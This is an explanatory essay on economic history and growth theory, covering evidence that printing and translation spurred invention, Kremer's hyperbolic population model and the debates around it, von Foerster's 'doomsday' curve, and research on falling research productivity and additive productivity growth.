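Jeremiah Dittmar found in 2011 that European cities with a printing press by 1500 grew 60 percent faster over the next century than otherwise similar cities. These cities had not been growing faster before they got presses. Printers might still have chosen cities that were about to prosper, so Dittmar also used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked, to predict which cities would get presses. The first printers learned the trade in Mainz and tended to set up nearby.

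City growth can come from trade as well as from new ideas, and printed manuals for merchants could have helped trade directly. The advantage of early printing also seems to have been temporary. When Squicciarini and Voigtländer used the same measures for French cities between 1750 and 1850, those that had printed early no longer grew faster, because by then presses were common and books travelled easily.

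Translation can matter as much as printing, because a book is useless to an engineer who can't read the language. In the nineteenth century most technical books were in a few Western European languages. After 1868 the Japanese government had many of them translated and had new Japanese words invented for the machines and processes they described. Réka Juhász, Shogo Sakabe and David Weinstein (2024) found that industries that could learn a lot from British patents gained ground on industries that could learn little, but only in countries whose people could read technical books in their own language. Japan began to show this pattern only once it had about as much technical writing in Japanese as Germany had in German in 1870.

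Japan also built railways, hired foreign engineers and reformed its schools in these years. Because the study compares industries within each country, such changes would explain the result only if they helped the same industries at the same time, which is possible. More importantly, the study is about a country catching up. Using a British method in Osaka raises Japanese output but adds nothing to the world's knowledge, at least until Japanese engineers improve on it.

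### From local effects to a world effect

Nearly all of these studies compare one group with another, but the claim that technology contributes to its own progress is about the total amount of invention. Two places can differ without any change in that total. Suppose two towns each produce 100 patents a year, and a new library in one attracts inventors from the other. If the inventors who move account for five patents a year, the towns now produce 105 and 95. Comparing them would suggest that the library raised invention by more than 10 percent, although the total is still 200.

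Moves like this probably explain a good part of the effect of colleges. Michael Andrews compared American counties that won a new college with the runners-up. According to Biasi and colleagues, agricultural patents and new crop varieties increased in the winning counties. But when Andrews matched local patents with college yearbooks, only a small share came from the college's own graduates and staff. Many of the other inventors may have moved to a growing town that they would not have chosen if the college had gone elsewhere. Migration is less of a problem for studies that follow people instead of places. Toivanen and Väänänen, for example, counted a Finn's patents wherever in Finland that person lived.

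Inventors can also duplicate each other's work without moving. When one town gets a library, its new inventors face about as much competition as before, because the number of inventors elsewhere has hardly changed. If every town gets one, inventors will duplicate each other's work more often, which is the effect λ measures. With λ at 0.5, a 10 percent increase in research effort everywhere produces only 4.9 percent more ideas, even though the same increase in one town alone would have raised that town's output by closer to 10 percent.

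Comparing towns can also understate the benefit of a library. Ideas are nonrival, so a discovery made in a library town can help inventors in the comparison town, which raises total invention but narrows the difference between the two towns. Nobody has measured these opposing errors well enough to say which is larger. The local estimate could easily be too low for basic science, where results travel freely, but is more likely to be too high for patents within one industry, where several firms are often racing for the same product.

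Patent counts are a poor measure of invention. Some patents cover trivial changes, and many important inventions were never patented. Moser found that only about one in nine of the British inventions at the 1851 world fair had a patent. Anything that makes people more likely to apply, such as a job in a large firm or a library full of examples, can increase patents without increasing invention. The Italian reform may have increased invention without increasing patents, since people who left manufacturing for public service or the professions could have made improvements there that they didn't patent.

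Finally, the published studies are an unrepresentative sample. Journals are more likely to publish a clear effect than a null result, although they do sometimes publish awkward findings, as with the Italian study. Researchers also need events with effects large enough to detect, so they study a town's first library, a country's first technical books or a sudden break between whole scientific communities. Those are the cases where people had lacked the most. A second library or a fifth year of university would presumably add less, so multiplying the measured effects by the whole historical increase in schooling or books would exaggerate how much invention it produced.

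## Did growth speed up over the long run?

If better technology led to more people, and more people found more ideas, population and technology should both have grown faster and faster for as long as people lived under Malthusian conditions. World population grew much faster in 1960 than in 1660 or in the Stone Age. It is less clear whether the pace rose steadily over thousands of years, as this feedback implies, or jumped once or twice for other reasons. Nearly everyone who has studied the question relies on the same few estimates of ancient population, and some of those are little better than guesses.

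### From two links to one equation

Kremer joined the two links in a short derivation. With a fixed amount of land, output is

Y = A · P^(1−α)

where A is technology, P is population and α is land's share of output. Income per person is therefore A / P^α. In a Malthusian economy the population grows or shrinks until income per person is back at some fixed level ȳ, which gives

P = (A / ȳ)^(1/α)

The growth rate of population is therefore 1/α times the growth rate of technology, or three times if α is one-third.

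The second step concerns how fast technology improves. Kremer assumes that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are, and that each invention raises technology by a certain percentage. Technology then grows at the rate g · P, where g is how inventive each person is. This is the idea production function with λ and φ both equal to 1. Putting the two steps together gives

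growth rate of population = (g / α) · P

Suppose a billion people improve technology by 0.1 percent a year. With α at one-third, population grows by 0.3 percent a year. Once there are two billion people, technology improves by 0.2 percent a year and population grows by 0.6 percent.

This kind of growth, where the percentage rate rises with the size of the thing growing, is called hyperbolic. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, but here, if one doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50 and the one after that 25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. No real population can double infinitely many times, so the equation has to fail at some point.

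Kremer's fuller model includes a reason for the failure. A population can only grow as fast as couples have children. When technology improves faster than that, income per person starts to rise. Kremer assumes, in line with the evidence he cites, that people have fewer children once incomes are high enough. The full model therefore predicts a long acceleration in population followed by a slowdown. This prediction is realistic, but it means that the slowdown since the 1960s can't count against the theory.

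### Kremer's test

Kremer tested the equation on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990, comparing population at the start of each period with average growth until the next. The best fit was

growth in percent a year = −0.002 + 0.524 × population in billions

If technology had improved at a steady pace regardless of population, the second number would have been about zero. The equation accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates (an R² of 0.92). The last column below applies it to some of Kremer's figures:

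| Start of period | Population | Actual growth a year | Growth from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.00 percent | 0.00 percent |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1000 | 265 million | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1300 | 360 million | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83 | 0.85 |
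| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.02 | 1.58 |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.81 | 2.33 |

The 92 percent figure overstates the fit, because most of the variation comes from the high growth rates of the twentieth century. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the coefficient hardly changed (0.504), but the share of variation explained fell to 62 percent.

The equation had already overshot by 1980 and is now far off. For a population of 8.3 billion, it gives growth of about 4.3 percent a year, enough to double the population in 16 years. Falling birth rates had brought actual growth down to about 1 percent a year by 2019, according to the United Nations, and it has slowed a little since.

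Kremer also considered whether technology could have accelerated regardless of population because each idea made the next easier to find. To match the population record with λ at zero, φ would have to be about 4, so every doubling of technology would make it grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and its growth did not speed up nearly that much. This is a good argument against self-accelerating technology. But Kremer grants that a series of particular historical events might also explain why growth sped up at some times and slowed at others, and his test can't rule that out.

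### The end of the world on Friday the 13th

Kremer was following three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who had found much the same pattern in 1960 without an economic model. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve

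population = 179 billion / (years left until 2026.87)^0.99

The formula divides by zero in mid-November 2026, and its exponent is so close to 1 that population doubles each time the number of years left until then halves. Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the doubling time was about 30 years in 1960 and should have fallen to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

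The precise day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that his paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years either way. On that prediction, the population could have become infinite at any time between spring 2021 and spring 2032. By the paper's calculation, Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300.

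The curve predicted the next three decades well. It gives 2.8 billion people for 1960 and 5.0 billion for 1990, compared with 3.0 and 5.3 billion in Kremer's data. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the curve in 1994, about halfway to that date. The curve then quickly rose far above the actual population. For the start of July 2026 it gives about 480 billion people, nearly 60 times the real number.

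The curve's fit to the distant past is less impressive than it seemed in 1960. On average, it came within about 7 percent of the population estimates that von Foerster and his colleagues had collected. But it gives 95 million people for AD 1, while Kremer's source gives 170 million. How well a curve fits ancient population can depend heavily on which estimates are used.

The anniversary brought several reassessments, including one by Birchenall in *Science*, the journal that had published the original paper. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, credits Birchenall with recovering the paper's modelling ideas, its successes and its eventual failure, but thinks he missed the irony. Rocha argues that von Foerster never expected a doomsday in 2026 and was suggesting that society would find some way to regulate its population. The original paper supports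 this reading, because it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the average family to just over two children, which is about the size families have since reached without one.

Even as a joke, the forecast is a useful warning. Its curve fit two thousand years of past growth and more than 30 years of growth after it was devised, but nothing in that fit indicated that the process behind the growth was about to change.

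### How good are the ancient figures?

Most of Kremer's figures come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of world population. They could use sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses for dates after 200 BC, but had only archaeology and anthropology for earlier dates. In a passage quoted by Open Philanthropy, they admit that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC back to what, as far as he could tell, was a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Seven of the 37 periods in Kremer's test begin in those years. Garfinkel also looked at other evidence, including radiocarbon-based estimates of regional populations, and judged that the best-grounded datasets are at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. He is confident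 that growth increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and he thinks a one-time transition fits the data at least as well.

It would take little error in the population estimates to remove the older trend. In Kremer's data, population grew by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061 percent a year from then until 1500, which looks like acceleration. If the population in AD 1 was one and a half times as large as McEvedy and Jones thought, growth would have been 0.042 percent a year before that date and 0.034 percent after it, a slight slowdown. A widely used historical database gives an uncertainty of 75 percent either way for AD 1, so a difference of 50 percent is entirely possible.

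Kremer anticipated doubts about the data and argued that random errors would work against his result, because if an estimate is too low, the growth after it looks too fast, which would make small populations seem to grow quickly. He added that if McEvedy and Jones had a theory in mind when they filled gaps, it was that populations jump suddenly and then level off. The first argument is correct if the errors are independent, but figures that all come from one paragraph probably share their errors. Kremer also got similar results from three other sets of population estimates, but these add little because demographers have long copied and adjusted one another's figures.

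Garfinkel has a theoretical objection as well. He found that with a more recent estimate of a key parameter, Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth at all. One can see how this might happen by letting λ and φ take any value. Population growth is then proportional to P^B, where

B = λ − α(1 − φ)

With λ at 1, φ at 1 and α at one-third, B is 1, as in Kremer's simple version. If φ is 0, B is two-thirds. But estimates of research productivity in the United States since 1930 imply that φ is about −2.1, which puts B just below zero, so growth would not speed up as population rises. If α, land's share, is only a tenth, B is about 0.7 even with φ at −2.1. It is also doubtful that an estimate based on modern American research applies to the Bronze Age.

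### Two replies to Garfinkel

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had commented on an early draft, accepted Garfinkel's main point that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. He also agreed that everyone should be less certain without them, but he did not think this favoured sudden jumps. He argued that when the data are poor, people fall back on what they already found plausible, and he found steady acceleration with random ups and downs more plausible than growth that stays constant for thousands of years and then jumps.

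Christiano argued partly that describing history as three periods of constant growth requires many parameters, or adjustable numbers, including three growth rates and the dates when one gave way to the next. With that many choices, a model can match almost any bumpy series, so a good match is weaker evidence for it. He also pointed out that the growth rate rose more or less continuously after 1500, the only part of the record that Garfinkel trusts, which doesn't fit a sudden switch between two constant rates. And he thought that people take the idea of separate revolutions seriously mainly because of tradition, the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects in population estimates.

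The argument about parameters is sound, but the one about growth after 1500 is weaker because Garfinkel's single transition need not be sudden. If Europe changed gradually over three centuries, through science, trade and coal, growth would also have risen continuously. Only data from before the transition can distinguish the two accounts, and those data are the worst. Another participant in the discussion objected that there are concrete explanations for particular leaps, such as the start of farming, but only vague ones for steady acceleration. Christiano answered that the Industrial Revolution has too many such explanations, and that many small causes spread over time add up to continuous change.

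The economist David Roodman, who had modelled the same history for Open Philanthropy, made a different criticism. Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to size, meaning that B equals 1. Roodman replied that any value above zero implies acceleration. If B is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If B is 0.55, each takes about 68 percent as long, and infinitely many doublings would still fit into a little over three times the length of the first. So evidence against B = 1 may count against Kremer's exact equation without refuting the general idea that growth accelerates. Garfinkel agreed that this was a fair criticism.

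Roodman also wanted a clearer standard for what counts as a good fit. Any curve fits any history if we can dismiss the differences as noise, so a proper test has to specify how the noise behaves.

### Roodman's random histories

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, tried to meet that standard. He used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he considers it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population is. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is 4 million people living on $400 each, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Put loosely, his model is

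growth rate = s · Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is gross world product, s is how strongly output feeds back into growth, and δ (delta) is a steady loss or gain from outside the loop, such as skills that people forget. The shocks arrive continuously and their effects build up. If an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, everything that depends on the wheel comes later too. Kremer's regression does not follow these consequences from one period to the next.

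Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so an economy that doubles in size grows about 46 percent faster. He used the fitted model to simulate alternative histories starting from the world of 10,000 BC. In a sample of 20, one economy took off by 3000 BC, while others had not by AD 5000. Chance alone could apparently have moved the Industrial Revolution by thousands of years. The model fits well, since actual world product stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories.

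Starting from 2019, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. That is not a realistic probability for the real world, because it assumes that the model is exactly right.

Roodman's own checks suggest that his model is not correct. He fitted it using only the data available before a given date and compared its forecast with what happened next. If the model were correct, outcomes would be scattered evenly over the range of forecasts. Instead, world product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecast range, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four most recent figures, from 1990 on, were all low. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than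 earlier history would suggest.

The predicted date of the explosion also moves later as more data are added. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years, to 2047. We would expect the date to move back almost as fast as time passes if growth had stopped accelerating.

The estimate of B isn't independent support for Kremer either. Roodman also took his ancient population figures from McEvedy and Jones, and where he had no figure for income per person before 1500, he assumed that it rose along with population. The early part of his series is therefore largely Kremer's data in another form. To test for errors, he raised or lowered all the old figures together, changing the oldest most, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But he didn't test what happens if one important figure, such as the one for AD 1,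 is wrong and the figures on either side of it are right.

When he applied the model to population instead of output, the median projected date of the explosion was 2175. The model fitted income per person badly. Incomes nearly stagnated for a long time and then rose suddenly, but in most of the simulated histories they took off thousands of years too early.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson thinks long-run growth came in distinct phases. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) describes two million years of world product as the combination of three economies, which he calls hunting, farming and industry, each with its own constant growth rate.

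In this model, total growth can speed up even though each part of the economy grows at a constant rate. If an old economy of 1,000 units grows by 0.1 percent a year and a new one of 1 unit grows by 1 percent, the total at first grows by about 0.1 percent a year because the new economy is so small. After about 770 years the two are the same size, and total growth continues to rise towards 1 percent.

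An earlier version of the paper, Hanson (1998), gives these estimates for his preferred model:

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The doubling time for industry is much shorter than the world economy's actual doubling time, which was about 15 years when Hanson wrote. He attributes this to the switch from farming to industry being gradual and still under way. The earlier switch from hunting to farming was sharper because the two competed for the same land, whereas industry and farming complemented each other.

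Hanson reports an average error of 1.7 percent for this model and 10 percent for the best hyperbola. But his model has eight parameters, so Christiano's point about parameters applies to it. To test the model, Hanson fitted it to data up to 1900 and forecast the twentieth century. It predicted 22-fold growth in output, but the actual increase was 37-fold. A related model with four growth modes predicted 35-fold growth, so the method can work well, though the two versions gave quite different forecasts from the same data.

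The figures for the hunting period are especially weak. One of the two earliest, about half a million people some 750,000 years ago, comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman noticed that the area and population density in that paper multiply to almost 10 million people, and when he wrote to Weiss, Weiss readily assumed there was a mistake. Hanson had adopted Weiss's half-million figure to replace one from 1960 that he considered speculative.

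### What each account predicts

In Kremer's fuller model, population growth slows as people get richer. The path of technology then depends on φ. If φ is 1, technology keeps accelerating for as long as population grows. If φ is below 1, which Kremer considers compatible with both the modern and the ancient record, the growth rate of technology settles at λ/(1 − φ) times that of population. Kremer roughly estimates λ at 1.2 and φ at 0.4, which makes the ratio 2. If population grows by 0.2 to 0.4 percent a year until it peaks, as current projections imply, technology growth would eventually slow to between 0.4 and 0.8 percent a year, unless a larger share of people did research.

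If Garfinkel is right that there was one transition, there is no long-run trend to extrapolate, and so less historical reason to expect another acceleration. He does not conclude that one is unlikely, however. Growth has jumped at least twice if the rise of farming is counted, and he has said that someone who was sure of this view should think at least one more jump is more likely than not, though he gave no date for it.

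Hanson's extrapolation is the most dramatic. Each of his growth modes grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before, so the next might double the economy in days or weeks, and it might arrive within a century. He rightly calls this only a weak suggestion, because it is based on two earlier transitions. The timing is even less certain. If each mode ends after output has multiplied by about the same amount, the next was due in 1976 or 1996. If one counts only each mode's own growth during the period when it led, the next is due around 2070.

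Roodman takes the model's projection of infinite output in 2047 as a sign that it leaves out something that starts to matter as growth speeds up, such as the time inventions take to spread or the limited supply of energy and natural resources. When he added a stock of natural resources that economic activity uses up, the model produced a boom followed by a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and could either boom or collapse.

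A newer study, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), conflicts with all of these forecasts of acceleration. (This is Callum Jones, not the economist whose models appear in earlier sections.) It found that total factor productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. Under this pattern, percentage growth slows as productivity rises, unless something increases the yearly gain.

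### Why the record can't settle it

The accounts differ most about the period between the spread of farming and 1500. Kremer's equation, applied to his own population figures, implies average growth of about 0.01 percent a year from 5000 BC to AD 1 and about 0.12 percent a year from AD 1 to 1500. With an exponent of 0.55 on population, the equation implies a smaller increase, to nearly four times the earlier rate. Hanson's farming mode implies a constant 0.08 percent a year across both periods. In the data, growth averaged 0.07 percent a year in the first period and 0.06 percent in the second.

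Taken at face value, those figures fit Hanson's account, or Garfinkel's single modern transition, better than a hyperbola. They suggest that Kremer's close fit depends heavily on the centuries after 1500. But the second period includes the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, which could have hidden a rising trend. The figures are also no more reliable here than when they seem to support Kremer. If the population in AD 1 was a third smaller than McEvedy and Jones thought, growth rose from 0.06 percent a year in the first period to 0.09 percent in the second.

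Evidence from after 1500 is much better, and all the accounts agree that growth rose until the middle of the twentieth century. They disagree about the slower growth since then, which could be a pause in a long acceleration, the end of a single transition or the middle of the gradual transition Hanson describes. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation. These processes take centuries, so a few decades are too short to tell the possibilities apart.

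Even perfect population figures would not show that the loop caused the acceleration. Better institutions, new sources of energy or growing trade could have produced a similar curve.

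## Why has growth stayed steady while research effort multiplied?

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, enough to make Americans roughly 20 times richer. Charles Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, notes that electricity, antibiotics, transistors and the internet arrived in those years, yet none moved growth far from 2 percent. Research effort grew much faster than income. By one estimate, US research effort was 23 times as large in the early 2000s as in the 1930s.

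Steady growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that more research effort means faster progress. In Romer's 1990 model, where φ is 1, the growth rate of technology is proportional to research effort, so an economy that grew by 1 percent a year in the 1930s would now be growing by 23 percent a year.

### Semi-endogenous growth

Charles Jones has argued since 1995 that φ must be well below 1. Dividing the idea production function by A gives the growth rate of technology:

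growth rate of A = θ · S^λ / A^(1−φ)

The bottom of the fraction rises as technology advances, so growth holds steady only if the top rises at the same rate, which happens when

growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of research effort / (1 − φ)

If λ is 1 and 1 − φ is 3, research effort that grows by 4 percent a year sustains technological growth of about 1.3 percent a year. If effort levels off, growth drops to 0.7 percent after 25 years and to less than 0.3 percent after a century. Over that century technology improves 1.7-fold, compared with 3.8-fold if effort had kept growing.

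Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. People inside the economy produce the ideas, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which is set outside the model. In this example, permanently doubling research effort would eventually make technology 26 percent more advanced than it would otherwise have been, but would not change the long-run growth rate.

With these numbers, technology could keep its own growth steady only if each 1 percent advance led to 3 percent more research effort. Effort did grow about three times as fast as technology in the twentieth century. But population and free time responded weakly to technology then, so most of the increase must have come from schooling and from firms and governments putting more people and money into research. Rising incomes probably paid for some of this, but there were other reasons to spend the money, such as the Cold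 War.

### Measuring research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether a fixed amount of research still produces the same percentage improvement. They define research productivity as the yearly percentage growth in a measured outcome, such as crop yields, divided by the number of researchers working to improve it. To estimate that number, they divide research spending by the average income of men with a college degree. If that income is $50,000, a laboratory that spends $10 million counts as 200 researchers, whether it spends the money on salaries or microscopes. Less able researchers usually earn less, so hiring them adds less to the total.

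The table gives some results from Bloom and colleagues' 2017 draft. The last column is their estimate of 1 − φ, assuming λ is 1.

| Field | Years | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | 1 − φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930s to 2000–2014 | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
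| Corn, including pest and weed control | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 |
| Cotton, including pest and weed control | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | None (a 1.7-fold rise) | −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | No estimate |
| Cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold | No estimate |

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. By 2014, each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Other reasonable choices about which firms' research to count give increases of between 8 and 26 times. Counting only Intel would give 347 times, because Intel did just 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971. That figure greatly exaggerates the increase because it leaves out firms such as Fairchild.

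Chips nevertheless have the lowest positive value of 1 − φ in the table. Research productivity fell 18-fold while the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold, so each doubling made the next only slightly harder. The total fall was large because the count doubled so many times. Bloom and colleagues think firms kept adding researchers because better chips were useful in so many other industries.

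Medicine needs different measures, because people don't live a constant percentage longer each year. For drugs, Bloom and colleagues counted new approvals. For cancer, they compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of published clinical trials. Trials became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, but then productivity fell. In 1985 each trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 with just over one. The number of trials is a crude measure of research effort, because trials vary enormously in size.

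Research productivity has fallen 41-fold across the whole economy, one of the largest declines Bloom and colleagues found. This figure includes gains from new fields, such as electric motors, that can make up for slowing progress in old ones, such as steam engines. Most of the fall comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort, while slower productivity growth accounts for less than a factor of two. Setting λ lower would attribute part of the fall to researchers duplicating one another's work, but Bloom and colleagues found that their conclusion held with λ at three-quarters.

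### Are ideas harder to find, or is growth?

The estimate for the whole economy uses total factor productivity to measure ideas, but productivity can change for other reasons. In Italy and Spain it fell for two decades, although neither country lost technical knowledge. Jones attributes the fall to misallocation, meaning that workers and capital were increasingly in the wrong firms or jobs. If American regulation or market power has also held productivity back, Bloom and colleagues' method would count that effect as a shortage of ideas.

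*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests separately whether research leads to ideas and whether ideas lead to growth. It matches American patents to census records of nearly all private employers from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose over the period. The ratio fell among firms listed on the stock market, whose data earlier researchers had often relied on, but listed firms account for a shrinking share of patents.

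A given firm's patents also responded more strongly to its research spending. Spending 10 percent more went with about 2.5 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.7 percent more by the 2010s. Growth in patents also became more strongly associated with growth in sales per worker. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the first years of the data and 3.7 points faster in the last.

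Growth weakened for reasons that affected firms in general, regardless of their patents. Between 2007 and 2012, patenting firms' sales fell by 6 percent, although growth in their patents alone predicted a 2 percent rise. Fort and colleagues can't identify the reasons. Firms may have been learning less from one another's ideas, which would still be a problem with how knowledge spreads.

Patents might have become easier to get, which would raise the number per research dollar even if firms produced no more ideas. But Fort and colleagues found similar increases when they counted only citations from other firms or only unusually novel patents, and worse patents should have weakened the link between patents and sales. Still, the links between research, patents and sales aren't necessarily causal, because having a promising product may lead a firm to spend more on research, file more patents and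 sell more.

The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Suppose 100 researchers produce 10 patents a year today, as they did 50 years ago. Patents per researcher haven't changed, but the stock of patents has grown, so 10 more patents increase it by a smaller percentage. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their results predict that more research will produce more patents, but not a higher growth rate of the patent stock. The idea production function also defines an idea as a unit of productivity, so φ will look low if research now adds less to productivity because of bad regulation. Better regulation could then raise growth in a way that it couldn't if discoveries were running out.

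Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, ask why companies would keep increasing their research if it were becoming 8 to 10 percent less productive every year. They find that in American manufacturing the revenue from an additional dollar of accumulated research has roughly doubled since the 1970s. They infer that innovations also become obsolete faster, as rivals replace them. For example, VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, appeared in 1979 and soon had more than 18 rivals. One of them, Lotus, took over the market in 1983.

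Faster obsolescence could explain why research is profitable for firms without speeding up economic growth. If a slightly better program takes $10 million in sales from an older one, its maker gains $10 million, but customers gain only the improvement. The evidence that products become obsolete faster is indirect, though. Ando and colleagues infer it partly by ruling out interest rates and taxes on research, which fell and so can't explain why returns rose.

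A shortage of equipment could also explain why growth has not risen with research effort. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk found that patent applications per unit of research labour rose by about 1 percent a year between 1968 and 2019. They conclude that laboratories lacked capital, and that ideas were not getting harder to find.

### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Bloom and colleagues admit that their paper might have been more accurately titled "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They count an idea as something that raises productivity by a certain percentage, so as productivity grows, each new idea has to add more than the last. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned why a fixed percentage gain should be the benchmark.

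Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity grows by roughly constant amounts rather than at a constant rate. If American total factor productivity is set at 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.025 every year, according to his later paper with Callum Jones and López-Salido. That gain was 2.5 percent growth at first, but only 1.25 percent forty years later, when productivity had reached 2. On this view, the slowdown that economists have puzzled over since the 1970s needs no special explanation.

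The three economists fitted an additive model and an exponential model to American data for 1947 to 1983 and used them to predict productivity up to 2019. The additive forecast came close, while the exponential one was much too high. In data from 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30 to 60 percent larger than the additive model's. In this account, income per person can grow faster than productivity because firms invest more as productivity rises and more people have gone to school and taken jobs. Income growth can therefore stay steady for a time while productivity growth slows.

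The additive pattern holds only within periods. Philippon finds that the yearly gain changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. In the American data, the gain more than tripled between the 1920s and 1950. The model cannot predict another such change, and if none occurs, percentage growth will gradually approach zero.

The statistical case is also weaker for earlier periods. Callum Jones and colleagues could not distinguish the two models using American data up to 1960. A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a critique that found exponential growth fit better over longer periods and attributed the additive model's recent success to its assumptions about random errors. But the additive model still performed better when Callum Jones and colleagues let the exponential growth rate drift over time, which makes the evidence since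 the Second World War fairly convincing.

Additive growth does not solve the puzzle. If research effort rose 23-fold while the yearly gain stayed the same, each researcher now adds about a twenty-third as much to productivity, even in absolute terms. Callum Jones and colleagues suggest that φ is close to zero, but with φ at zero and λ at 1, 23 times the effort should produce 23 times the yearly gain. Their figure makes sense only if true research effort has hardly grown or extra researchers mostly duplicate existing work. They point out that formal research spending covers only a fraction of innovative activity. But total effort could have stayed flat only if informal tinkering shrank about as fast as organised research grew, and nobody has shown that it did.

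### The burden of knowledge

Discoveries can become harder to make even if just as many remain. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. As Bloom and colleagues summarise his evidence, the age at which inventors first patent has risen, and research teams have grown.

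Suppose a chemist retires at 65. If she finishes training at 25, she has 40 years for research. If she finishes at 30, she has 35, an eighth less. She can avoid the longer training by specialising, but then she knows less about neighbouring fields and has to spend time working with colleagues who know them.

The average team behind a patentable invention in the United States has grown by 17 percent a decade, according to the Center for Global Development. If larger teams produced no better inventions than smaller ones, this growth alone would reduce inventions per researcher by about 1.6 percent a year, just under a third of the decline Bloom and colleagues found for the whole economy. The true share could be smaller, since large teams may tackle more valuable problems and cheap communication has made working together easier.

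The burden of knowledge complicates the evidence that access to records helps inventors. A library makes earlier work easier to find, but inventors still have to learn it, and each new work may lengthen the training of later inventors. Teaching can reduce this burden. Only a few mathematicians understood calculus in 1700, but many teenagers learn it today. Inventors also don't have to study every theory that later work replaced. The burden grows only when new knowledge accumulates faster than people can simplify or discard the old.

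### Where American growth came from

If each percent of growth takes more and more research, the United States must have kept adding to its research effort, or found growth elsewhere. It did both. Charles Jones divides the 2 percent annual growth in income per person since about 1950 as follows:

| Source | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | The length of a life |
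| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | Everyone working |
| Better use of talent | 0.3 | Everyone in the job that suits them best |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | Everyone doing research |
| Population growth | 0.3 | None while population keeps growing |

Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, or a little under a year per decade. Each year of schooling raises a worker's output by 5 to 7 percent, which gives the 0.5 points. The second line comes from women entering paid work. For the third, Jones uses an estimate of what the economy gained as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined. He calls this estimate very uncertain, partly because workers and capital may have become less well allocated in other ways.

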